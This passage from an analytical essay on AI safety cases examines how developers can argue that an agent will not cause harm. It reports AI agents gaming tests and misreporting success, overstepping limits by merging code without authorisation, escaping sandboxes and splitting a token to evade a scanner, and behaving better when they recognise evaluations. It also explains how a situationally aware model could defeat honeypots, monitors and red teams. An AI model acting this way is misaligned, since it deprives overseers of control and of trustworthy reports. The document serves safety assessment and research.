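The comparison also revealed routes to harm that the team had missed or barely considered. NPSA groups insider events into theft or disclosure of information, sabotage, giving outsiders access, corruption of processes (such as fraud), and violence. RobotCorp's case concentrates on sabotage. The team was surprised to find that it had paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets, and none to an agent that manipulates employees or makes a malicious employee more skilled. It had also left out an agent that gives outsiders access, because it thought misuse belonged in another safety case. The team acknowledges that this might have been a mistake in a real project.

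In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) also apply ideas from personnel security to AI, but they focus on trustworthiness. They describe the purpose of personnel security as ensuring that people or AI systems with access are trustworthy and remain so. They also point out that outsiders could subvert an AI system through hidden prompts or corrupted training data. An agent that was trustworthy when it arrived could therefore become dangerous without developing goals of its own.

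RobotCorp can borrow only so much from personnel security. Martin and Mercer call it an immature discipline and say that many of its established practices have little empirical support. Some of its warning signs also don't apply to an AI agent. NPSA tells employers to look out for stress, social withdrawal and behaviour that seems out of character, but an agent has no family or finances to worry about, and it may behave differently simply because someone changed its prompt. To include motivation in its case, RobotCorp would need evidence about how this model behaves when it has both the ability and the opportunity to cause harm.

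## Arguing directly that the model will not cause harm

Evidence about motivation belongs in a trustworthiness argument, where the developer must show that the model will hardly ever attempt harm, even if an attempt would succeed.

A claim precise enough to test might read:

> Fewer than 1 in 40,000 runs of this version of the model, with these tools and instructions, will include an action that would cause severe harm if nobody stopped it.

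The claim is worded "do something" rather than "try to cause harm" so that it also covers harm the model doesn't intend. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took the instruction to include notifications from the monitoring system. It meant no harm, so a claim about malice alone would have missed the incident. The claim specifies the version, tools and instructions because the model's tendencies may change with any of them. If the developer says only that the model is aligned, a tester doesn't know what to measure.

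When testing a model's tendency to cause harm, a refusal is the result, whereas in a test of ability it hides whether the model can do the task. The tester therefore has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and perhaps a reason, but must not tell it to misbehave. Otherwise the test would measure obedience.

When a safety case argues directly that a model will not cause harm, the model's limited ability can hide its tendency to try. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitor in 10 per cent of runs and succeeds in one in twenty attempts. A tester who counts only disabled monitors will report a rate of 0.5 per cent, but a more skilful successor with the same tendency could disable the monitor in 10 per cent of runs. The tester should therefore count attempts, including clumsy ones, and check that the model was able to notice the opportunity.

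In 2024, Anthropic sketched three safety cases for a future model whose developer could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, including sandbagging and undermining monitoring. One relies on inspecting the model's internal activity, one on control and one on the incentives in training. Anthropic knew of no promising way to show in general that a model is not malign, so in the incentives sketch it tried to rule out one way the model could become malign. Anthropic judged that none of the three sketches fully succeeded.

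### Behaviour in realistic tests

The most common evidence comes from honeypots, which are scenarios where the model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. A clean record is good evidence only if the scenarios cover the situations that matter and the model behaves in them as it would in real use.

In its control sketch, Anthropic said the simulated situations should be so varied and realistic that a deployed model could never be confident that a high-stakes opportunity was real. The developer would check this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell tests from real cases. If the classifier does badly, the model probably cannot tell them apart either. Anthropic suspected that this check was too hard to pass, since the classifier might pick up a trivial difference that the model would never use. A test that simply asked the model to sort the cases,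 without preparation, would be too easy to pass, and Anthropic found it hard to justify any particular check of intermediate difficulty.

Current tests fall well short of this, and their results depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. The start-up Gray Swan measured reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a scoring system without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time on a different benchmark, which was still in development. Both figures could be right, so a developer who wants to use one of them has to explain why its scenarios resemble the planned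 use.

Even the ranking of two models can change from one setting to another. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra breaks safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A company that planned to give Astra hacking tools should give more weight to AISI's result than to the overall comparison.

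Developers do act on such measurements. In the same month, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. A developer needs only some credible evidence of bad behaviour to hold a model back, but to release one because it behaved well, the developer has to show that the tests would have found bad behaviour if it existed.

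Fixed tests are poor at finding problems nobody expected. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing them with adversarial auditing, in which AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, the failures they found include models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were blocking their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. These findings show what a model might do but not how often it would do it, because a failure that an auditor has to search for may be rare in ordinary use.

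### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness threatens all of this evidence, and it is rising. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had increased from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released around the same time, called out its testers or refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes how Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

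In December 2026, OpenAI reported that its models become better at detecting tests with each generation. They notice artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A developer therefore cannot assume that a test realistic enough to fool one generation will fool the next.

Models may behave better when they know they are in a test. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

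OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite. It compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases.

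The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it took the warning itself for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective substantially raised the success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

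This may explain why peralice's single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The line gives measuring behaviour as the objective, and a model aiming to do well on such a test will stop cheating.

A tester who misleads a model about the purpose of a test can therefore make the model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen found that their models behaved better in real use than in tests. This gap is not a reliable safety margin, because they compared only six models and matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. The next model may guess the objective correctly every time, and it could then behave worse in real use than in tests.

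Many models still mention in their written reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) presents this as a chance to study the problem directly while it lasts. Counts of how often models recognise tests may already be too low. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

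### How many clean runs a low failure rate requires

If a model causes harm in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 40,000, the developer needs enough runs that a model with exactly that failure rate would get through them all only one time in twenty:

(1 − 1/40,000)ⁿ = 0.05
n ≈ 3 × 40,000 = 120,000

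The Wilson method gave about 154,000 for the same rate in RobotCorp's case because it sets both a lower and an upper limit, while this calculation sets only an upper limit.

If the model recognises one run in five as a test and the developer discards those runs, 120,000 usable runs require 150,000 in total.

| Situation | Runs needed to support a rate below 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|
| Every run is usable, no failures | 120,000 |
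| The model recognises one run in five, no failures in the rest | 150,000 |
| The model recognises four runs in five, no failures in the rest | 600,000 |
| Every run is usable, one failure | 190,000 |
| The model recognises every run as a test | No number is enough |

In the last row, the model's behaviour in tests is no longer evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. If a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves well only then, it is just as likely as a harmless model to produce a billion clean test runs.

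Discarding runs works only if the developer can tell which ones the model recognised as tests. Suppose the model mentions a test in 20 per cent of runs but recognises another 60 per cent without saying so. The developer would stop at 150,000 runs, believing that 120,000 were usable, when the real number was 30,000. The supported rate would then be 1 in 10,000. The discarded runs may also be the ones that matter most, since a chance to do enormous damage looks more contrived than a request to fix a bug.

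The runs must also be independent. A developer could reach 120,000 runs by running each of 1,200 scenarios 100 times. But if the scenario determines whether the model misbehaves, the repetitions add almost no evidence, and the result supports a rate of only about 1 in 400.

A limit on risk over time must also be converted into a rate per run. RobotCorp allowed a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from scheming over three months. If its agent did 1,000 runs in that time, the rate per run would have to be about 1 in 40 million, which would take 120 million clean runs to show. Testing alone will never produce that many. Real use might, but only after the company has already taken the risk.

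### Behaviour in real use

Records of real use show how the model behaves when doing its job with real tools and users. To use them as evidence that the model will not cause harm, the developer still has to assume that its monitors notice misbehaviour, that future work will resemble past work and that the model has already had opportunities to do harm. For example, if the model has never had access to a payment system, the records don't show how it would use one.

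Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent a severe case of misrepresenting success. Agents merged code without authorisation, claimed approvals they didn't have, and disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. Few of these cases would come close to RobotCorp's definition of unacceptable harm. But a developer who says that its model does not act behind its users' backs has to account for a rate hundreds of times higher than 1 in 40,000. Even with no failures, a sample of this size would only support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 2,900.

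Real use can also reveal kinds of failure that the tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment to publish a result on GitHub, although its users had told it to post only to Slack. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later.

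OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

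The episode supports using tests based on real incidents, since OpenAI found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It gives weaker support to a trustworthiness argument because the restored model worked under a new monitor, so its good record reflects both its tendencies and the monitoring.

Models can show evaluation awareness even in real use. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison mentioned being tested in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. If a model behaves well because it mistakes real use for a test, its behaviour may get worse when it learns to tell the difference.

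### Checking the tests on deliberately misaligned models

A clean test result is stronger evidence if the same test catches models known to misbehave. Researchers can train such models on purpose, give them to a team that doesn't know how they were made, and see whether the team finds the problem. In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic proposed running this as a game in which one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular situation and the other tries to catch it with the developer's full set of tests and safeguards.

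The developer has to assume that natural misalignment would look like the artificial kind. A hidden trigger that researchers insert may be much harder or much easier to find than anything ordinary training would produce. Anthropic therefore required the attacking team to explain how its model could arise in training, but admitted that people could interpret this rule in ways that favoured either side. It also worried that a team refining its methods against the same few models would learn to catch only those.

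Anthropic's sketch also has only three misaligned models for checking its detection method. If the method catches all three, it could still miss up to 63 per cent of similar models, at 95 per cent confidence. Catching 20 out of 20 would lower that limit to about 14 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent would take 59 out of 59.

One model that Anthropic has since built shows how a test can miss misalignment. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on benchmarks. Yet it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet.

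Hacker Opus did behave badly when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment. Qi and colleagues were studying how flawed training tasks affect a model, not checking a safety case, but a developer who had run only the ordinary alignment tests would have passed Hacker Opus. The condition that brought out the bad behaviour was also odd, since a visible grader is just what a tester would remove to make a scenario realistic.

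### Looking inside the model

If a developer could read a model's intentions from its internal activity, it would matter less whether the model behaved differently in tests. Anthropic's interpretability sketch uses *features*, patterns in that activity that seem to correspond to concepts such as deception. The developer finds the features related to sabotage and monitors them during use. The user gets a notice when a feature of moderate concern activates, and the session ends when one of high concern does.

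The developer must never train the model on these features, because that could teach it to suppress them. The developer must also assume that dangerous reasoning always activates a known feature. Anthropic listed reasons for doubt, including that the method may not find every feature and that a feature's meaning may change during a long task. A feature for planning harm may also fire when the model is only writing about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain.

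Ending sessions is a form of control, but the sketch also contains an experiment on tendency. The developer runs the same honeypot twice, once with text describing unmonitored real use and once with text describing a test. Both times, the developer strengthens the features for truth so that the model treats the description as true. If the model behaves equally well in both versions, its good behaviour probably does not depend on recognising tests.

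Transformer reports that Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found that features for suspicious or fake content had grown stronger during training, and then suppressed those features. After that, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. So its behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, even when it hadn't mentioned them.

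Even with these features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests accounted for only part of the improvement. It also suggested a harmless mechanism, that a model pays more attention to its principles when it notices a test. This is plausible, but it does not help a developer predict what the model will do without that extra attention.

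With this method, a developer can report how often the model misbehaves when recognition is suppressed, which is a better estimate than the raw test score. This is an advance on 2024, when the experiment was hypothetical. It is not proof, because nobody can be sure that the researchers suppressed all of the recognition, and Anthropic warned in its sketch that artificial changes to a model's internal activity might make it behave abnormally.

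### Arguing from the incentives in training

The last kind of evidence is about how the model came to have its tendencies. Before its final training, a language model can imitate many sorts of character, some of them deceptive. In its third sketch, Anthropic asks whether the final training would make the deceptive ones more common:

1. Give the model a private scratchpad that does not affect its reward, and adjust the model until it reasons deceptively in 10 to 90 per cent of its answers.
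2. Use a weaker, trusted model to sort the answers into deceptive and honest ones, and compare their average rewards.
3. Divide the deceptive answers into types, and check that no type earns more than honest answers do.
4. Train the model, and check that deception becomes rarer.

If training never rewards deception, it gives the model no reason to adopt it. This argument is attractive because it does not depend on fooling the model in a test. But the developer must assume that the model was not consistently deceptive to begin with, that training that rewards hidden deception would also reward deception in the scratchpad, and that any deceptive tendency acquired in training would show up during training. Anthropic called these assumptions plausible but not watertight.

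The conclusion is also narrow. Anthropic's sketch covers only a model that monitors or grades other models and is trained on human preferences. It leaves out training on long tasks with automatic scoring, which Anthropic expected to be used for the best models. A model that was deceptive 1 per cent of the time at the start of training could also stay that way if training neither encouraged nor discouraged deception. Anthropic thought this rate might be acceptable for a model that grades others, but it is 400 times the limit of 1 in 40,000.

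Hacker Opus gives some support to this approach, since a developer who had examined its training environments would have seen that they rewarded cheating. But a developer who finds a bad incentive cannot yet predict how far its effects will spread. In earlier work from 2025 by Owain Evans and colleagues, also described in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a model that learned to write insecure code became immoral in general. In Hacker Opus, the cheating spread only to other graded tasks.

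Under a November 2026 agreement, Apollo Research is now assessing four claims from inside OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Together, these claims are close to a full trustworthiness argument with a control argument as backup. Apollo will publish its findings in two reports.

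### Can this evidence support deployment?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Outside assessors treat motive as something they can investigate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, much as NPSA does for human insiders.

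Relying on such evidence is most justified when the developer can see failures and undo them. A company that lets a coding agent draft internal tools can watch what the agent does and stop using it if its record gets worse. The company can learn something useful from 5,000 clean runs without establishing that the failure rate is as low as 1 in 40,000.

But when the harm is severe, a single failure may be too many. Anthropic thought it was inherently very hard to give rigorous guarantees about a model from its outputs alone. Dassanayake and colleagues call current methods for showing that a model is trustworthy largely insufficient. Honeypots fail if the model recognises them, and training logs that show a model being steered away from deception do not prove that it will avoid manipulation once deployed.

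A rough calculation shows how far there is to go. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model would cause severe harm when it believed nobody was watching. The developer's tests have caught 20 out of 20 deliberately misaligned models, so they might miss 14 per cent, and a well-behaved model always passes. If the model passes:

(0.10 × 0.14) / (0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90) ≈ 1.5%

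That is a considerable improvement on 10 per cent, but to bring the figure down to 1 in 40,000, the tests could miss no more than about one misaligned model in 4,400. Showing that would take testing more than 13,000 different misaligned models and catching every one. The starting figure of 10 per cent is a guess. Someone who began at 0.1 per cent would need far less evidence, but most of their confidence would then come from the guess.

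The sceptics therefore have the better argument about severe harm at present. Behavioural evidence can justify a limited deployment under observation, and can certainly justify stopping one, but it cannot show on its own that a target like RobotCorp's has been met.

### What it costs and what outsiders can check

Somebody has to read the test runs as well as pay for them. peralice at first thought the automatic grader was wrongly accusing Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's own account of its work sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. Reading can also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the bill for AI models in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident at roughly $400,000. The models helped to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and a large store of messages, so the bill was around $300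 per transcript. Those transcripts were exceptionally long, but even at a tenth of the price, reading 120,000 would cost about $3.7 million. METR also had to worry about whether the AI was truthfully reporting what other AI had done.

A less obvious drawback is that the developer must set aside tests and internal measurements that it never trains on, even when they reveal a fault it would like to fix. If it trains the model to pass a test, passing no longer shows much about the model's tendencies.

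Outsiders can test any public model themselves, as Gray Swan and peralice did, and part of Zhang's data came from a public collection of coding sessions. But outsiders need the developer's help to see most real conversations, the training environments or the internal activity of a closed model.

Developers have begun to give some independent evaluators inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, on the grounds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic has given up the right to block their publications. Anthropic can still ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as details of a model's architecture, and METR can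 say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter. Its team of six has four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

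All of this access is voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Readers of these assessments should look for what the assessors asked to see and did not get, particularly training environments and records of internal use.

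## Choosing among the arguments and combining them

A safety margin, a control argument and a trustworthiness argument rest on different evidence, so a developer who cannot support one may still be able to support another.

| | Safety margin | Control argument | Trustworthiness argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Ability tests, a minimum try rate and a forecast of later gains | Failed attacks by a strong red team, and response times | Behaviour in realistic tests and real use, and training records |
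| Weakest assumption | The model tried hard enough | The red team was at least as strong as the model | The model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Who can check it | Anyone can repeat public tests, but checking effort requires permission to fine-tune the model | Red teams with access to the safeguards and logs | Assessors who can see training data, internal activity and records of use |
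| Cost in usefulness | Restricts some models that are safe | Slows or interrupts legitimate work | Delays release, but restricts the model little afterwards |
| What makes it expire | A more capable version, or better tools around the same one | A new way past the safeguards, a stronger model or wider access | Retraining, better recognition of tests or a serious incident |

Few outsiders have the access that a trustworthiness argument requires. A company that only buys access to the model does not get model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data or access to monitoring systems. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors may receive any of these kinds of access, depending on what each evaluation needs.

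### A decision procedure

The choice depends on how well the developer can elicit effort from the model, who controls the deployment, and how severe the harm could be.

1. Work out the lowest try rate that the evidence supports, and from it the model's highest plausible ability. If that is below the dangerous level, keep the inability argument and add a safety margin. If it isn't, stop claiming inability, however low the test score.
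2. Find out who decides what the model can reach, who watches it and who can stop it. A developer who does all this can make a control argument. If a customer does it, the developer can only state conditions, and the customer has to show that it meets them. Nobody can make a control argument for weights that anyone can download.
3. Ask whether somebody would notice a failure in time to undo it. If so, one argument may be enough. If a single failure would be unacceptable, look for at least two supports that would not fail for the same reason.
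4. If no argument is good enough, narrow the use until one is, or wait.

| Situation | Failures can be undone | One failure is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence of effort, controlled deployment | Safety margin | Safety margin and control |
| Good evidence of effort, uncontrolled deployment | Safety margin that allows for fine-tuning by others | A much wider margin, or no release |
| Poor evidence of effort, controlled deployment | Basic safeguards and a record of good behaviour | Several unrelated safeguards, with trustworthiness evidence as support |
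| Poor evidence of effort, uncontrolled deployment | Trustworthiness evidence | No release |

Suppose a coding agent runs on the developer's own servers and writes internal tools. Even if the developer cannot show that the agent tried in the stealth tests, basic safeguards and a good record may justify using it, because the worst likely result is a broken tool. If the developer then gives the agent access to a payment system, the safety case needs a full control argument, even though the model and its test scores have not changed.

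Downloadable weights often belong in the right-hand column because the developer can't recall them. A failure that would be easy to undo on the developer's own servers may be permanent once thousands of people have copies.

The procedure never relies on trustworthiness alone when the harm is severe, because behavioural tests cannot yet support a failure rate as low as RobotCorp's. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, see another reason for caution, which is that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

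As models improve, the procedure will rule out more deployments, because it is harder to show that a model that understands tests did its best on them, and harder to build safeguards against a model that is better at breaking them. A developer under commercial pressure to release will be tempted to decide that the harm is less severe than it first thought.

### Falling back from inability to control

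In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) work through an example in much the same order. They first try to argue that the model cannot scheme, next that a scheming model could not cause catastrophic harm, and then that safeguards would stop it. Finally, they add evidence that the model is aligned.

They divide the risk into three factors:

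P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

Suppose a developer puts these at 50 per cent, 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent, which makes the risk 1 in 20,000. If the model turns out to be able to scheme, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. If the developer also stops relying on the model's alignment, the case depends on the safeguards alone and the risk rises to 1 in 200. These figures are only illustrative, and Balesni and colleagues warn that any numbers from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

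The safety case starts with the ability to scheme because ruling it out addresses the widest range of harms. If a model cannot scheme, harmful behaviour of any kind should be easy to catch. A model has this ability if, given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, it could realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and respond by playing along, evading the oversight or changing the overseer's goals.

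Specifying the goal and the incentive is a good way to separate ability from tendency in a mixed prerequisite, because the developer no longer has to ask whether the model would tend to scheme on its own. But the test still depends on the model pursuing the goal the tester gives it.

Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that the best models were close to this kind of reasoning, but only in a form that people could easily oversee. The argument also has a gap because someone could fine-tune a model to plant code flaws that it would never have devised on its own.

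If the developer can't show that the model is unable to scheme, the developer can instead argue that the model couldn't do catastrophic harm even without safeguards. This takes more work, because the developer has to test every ability that could lead to such harm, not just the ability to scheme. Once the model has some of those abilities, the developer argues from control, which means arguing that the safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm even if the model schemed.

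So each step assumes something worse about the model and requires more from the developer. Alignment comes last because Balesni and colleagues considered the science too immature for a core argument. As supporting evidence, alignment can justify a lower risk estimate than the control argument alone, and the case still holds if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

### Sandbagging at every step

A developer who falls back to a control argument still needs evidence that the model is not sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues ask for this evidence in all three core arguments, including control, where the developer has to know that the red team is stronger than the model. They describe three ways to get this evidence.

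One argument is that the model cannot sandbag, for example because it cannot detect oversight. Balesni and colleagues rule out this argument when the ability being tested is itself necessary for sandbagging. That probably means it can't be used for tests of situational awareness, where it would be circular in the way that Google DeepMind's reviewers criticised.

Another option is to monitor the model's reasoning for signs that it intends to sandbag. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered this impossible if the model could reason entirely out of sight.

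The remaining option is to prevent sandbagging, mainly by fine-tuning the model on examples of excellent work. But long tasks can take the model into situations the examples didn't cover, and if it noticed the difference, it might start holding back again.

The examples can also teach the wrong method. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations. If every training example derives an exact solution on paper, the model will probably write fewer simulations and score lower than it could have. An honest model would then look weaker after training meant to bring out its full ability.

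### How OpenAI combines the arguments

OpenAI uses several arguments at once and changes how much it relies on each as a model moves from training to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are still an aspiration, and OpenAI doubts that they can yet match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

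The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning and not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They draw on both trustworthiness and control:

- To improve the model's tendencies, the developer removes training tasks that reward cheating and penalises attempts to exploit the tests.
- To contain the model, the developer attacks its own isolated environments, using versions of the model taken from the training run.
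- To catch what gets through, the developer monitors the run live, can pause it automatically and keeps records that nobody can alter.

OpenAI also recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting blocking thresholds. This is a useful addition to a safety case, but a threshold will not help much if the developer counts only cases in which the model says it suspects a test.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full set a good aspirational list and says that following it would put the industry miles ahead of current practice. But he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists. A developer could complete every item on a list without showing that the items together make the system safe.

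OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to deployment. During training, when alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, in virtual machines on an isolated network. As models get wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

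This order makes sense because isolation is easiest to maintain during training. Once employees use the model for real work, they may want it to reach the internet, Slack and the company's code, and each connection weakens the isolation. By then, the developer should also know more about how the model behaves.

It does mean the case depends more on the model's tendencies just when the model gets more opportunities to cause harm. OpenAI's isolation measures mostly protect the company's research environment, so they should not reassure a customer much. The customer needs to know how strong the alignment evidence is and which of the other controls come with the product.

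An incident on 20 September shows the value of basing a safety case on more than one argument. Isolation failed when a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later.

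OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The company has also built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If both systems work as described, most of the delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. But the incident is only one success, against a model that had gained limited access.

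### When one cause defeats several supports

Several supports can make a case much stronger if they fail independently. Suppose a case has three, as RobotCorp's did with its inability argument, physical limits and code oversight, and each fails 1 time in 35. The chance that all three fail is:

(1/35)³ = 1/42,875

That is about 1 in 43,000, just inside RobotCorp's allowance of 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Now suppose there is also a common cause, a single fact or event that defeats all three supports, and that it occurs with probability c:

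risk = c + (1 − c) × (1/35)³

If c is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 1 in 980. The common cause accounts for almost all of it, so improving the supports hardly helps. Even if each support failed only 1 time in 100, the risk would still be about 1 in 1,000. To keep the risk within 1 in 40,000 with the original supports, the developer must show that the common cause occurs less than about 1 time in 600,000.

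A common cause can make all the supports much more likely to fail together, even if it doesn't defeat every one outright. Suppose there are three supports and a 5 per cent chance that the model is aware enough to make each fail half the time. Otherwise, each fails only about 1 time in 270. Somebody who examined any one support alone would find that it fails about 1 time in 35. Yet all three would fail together about 1 time in 160, because most of their failures happen in the same 5 per cent of cases.

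Situational awareness could easily be such a cause. A model that knows when developers are testing it, and why, could:

- underperform on ability tests, which would undermine the safety margin
- lead the developer to hire too weak a red team, and then use its knowledge of the monitors to avoid them, which would undermine the control argument
- behave well in honeypots, which would undermine the trustworthiness argument

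The developer might then have three favourable sets of results, all wrong for the same reason.

The best protection is at least one support that would hold even if the model understood its situation perfectly. RobotCorp's physical limits are a good example. An isolated computer is less reliable, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Using AI to check AI can create another common cause of failure. OpenAI tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If those models held back, the isolation would look better than it is, and it might later have to contain the same models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defence against other models. That may be the only practical way to keep up with the work, but a fault shared by a family of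 models could then affect the attacker, the monitor and the red team.

Nobody has good data on how often such causes occur, so the value of c will usually be a guess. A reviewer can still list plausible causes and, for each one, cross out every support it would defeat. If any cause leaves no support, the developer should not multiply the failure rates together.

### The objection from safety engineering

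Safety engineers might object to choosing an argument after the model exists. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this kind of criticism of AI safety cases in general. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. They think the AI literature concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy.

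They compare this with aerospace. Engineers do test how an engine copes with birds, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. They warn that a safety case that leaves out such decisions can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer already wanted to do.

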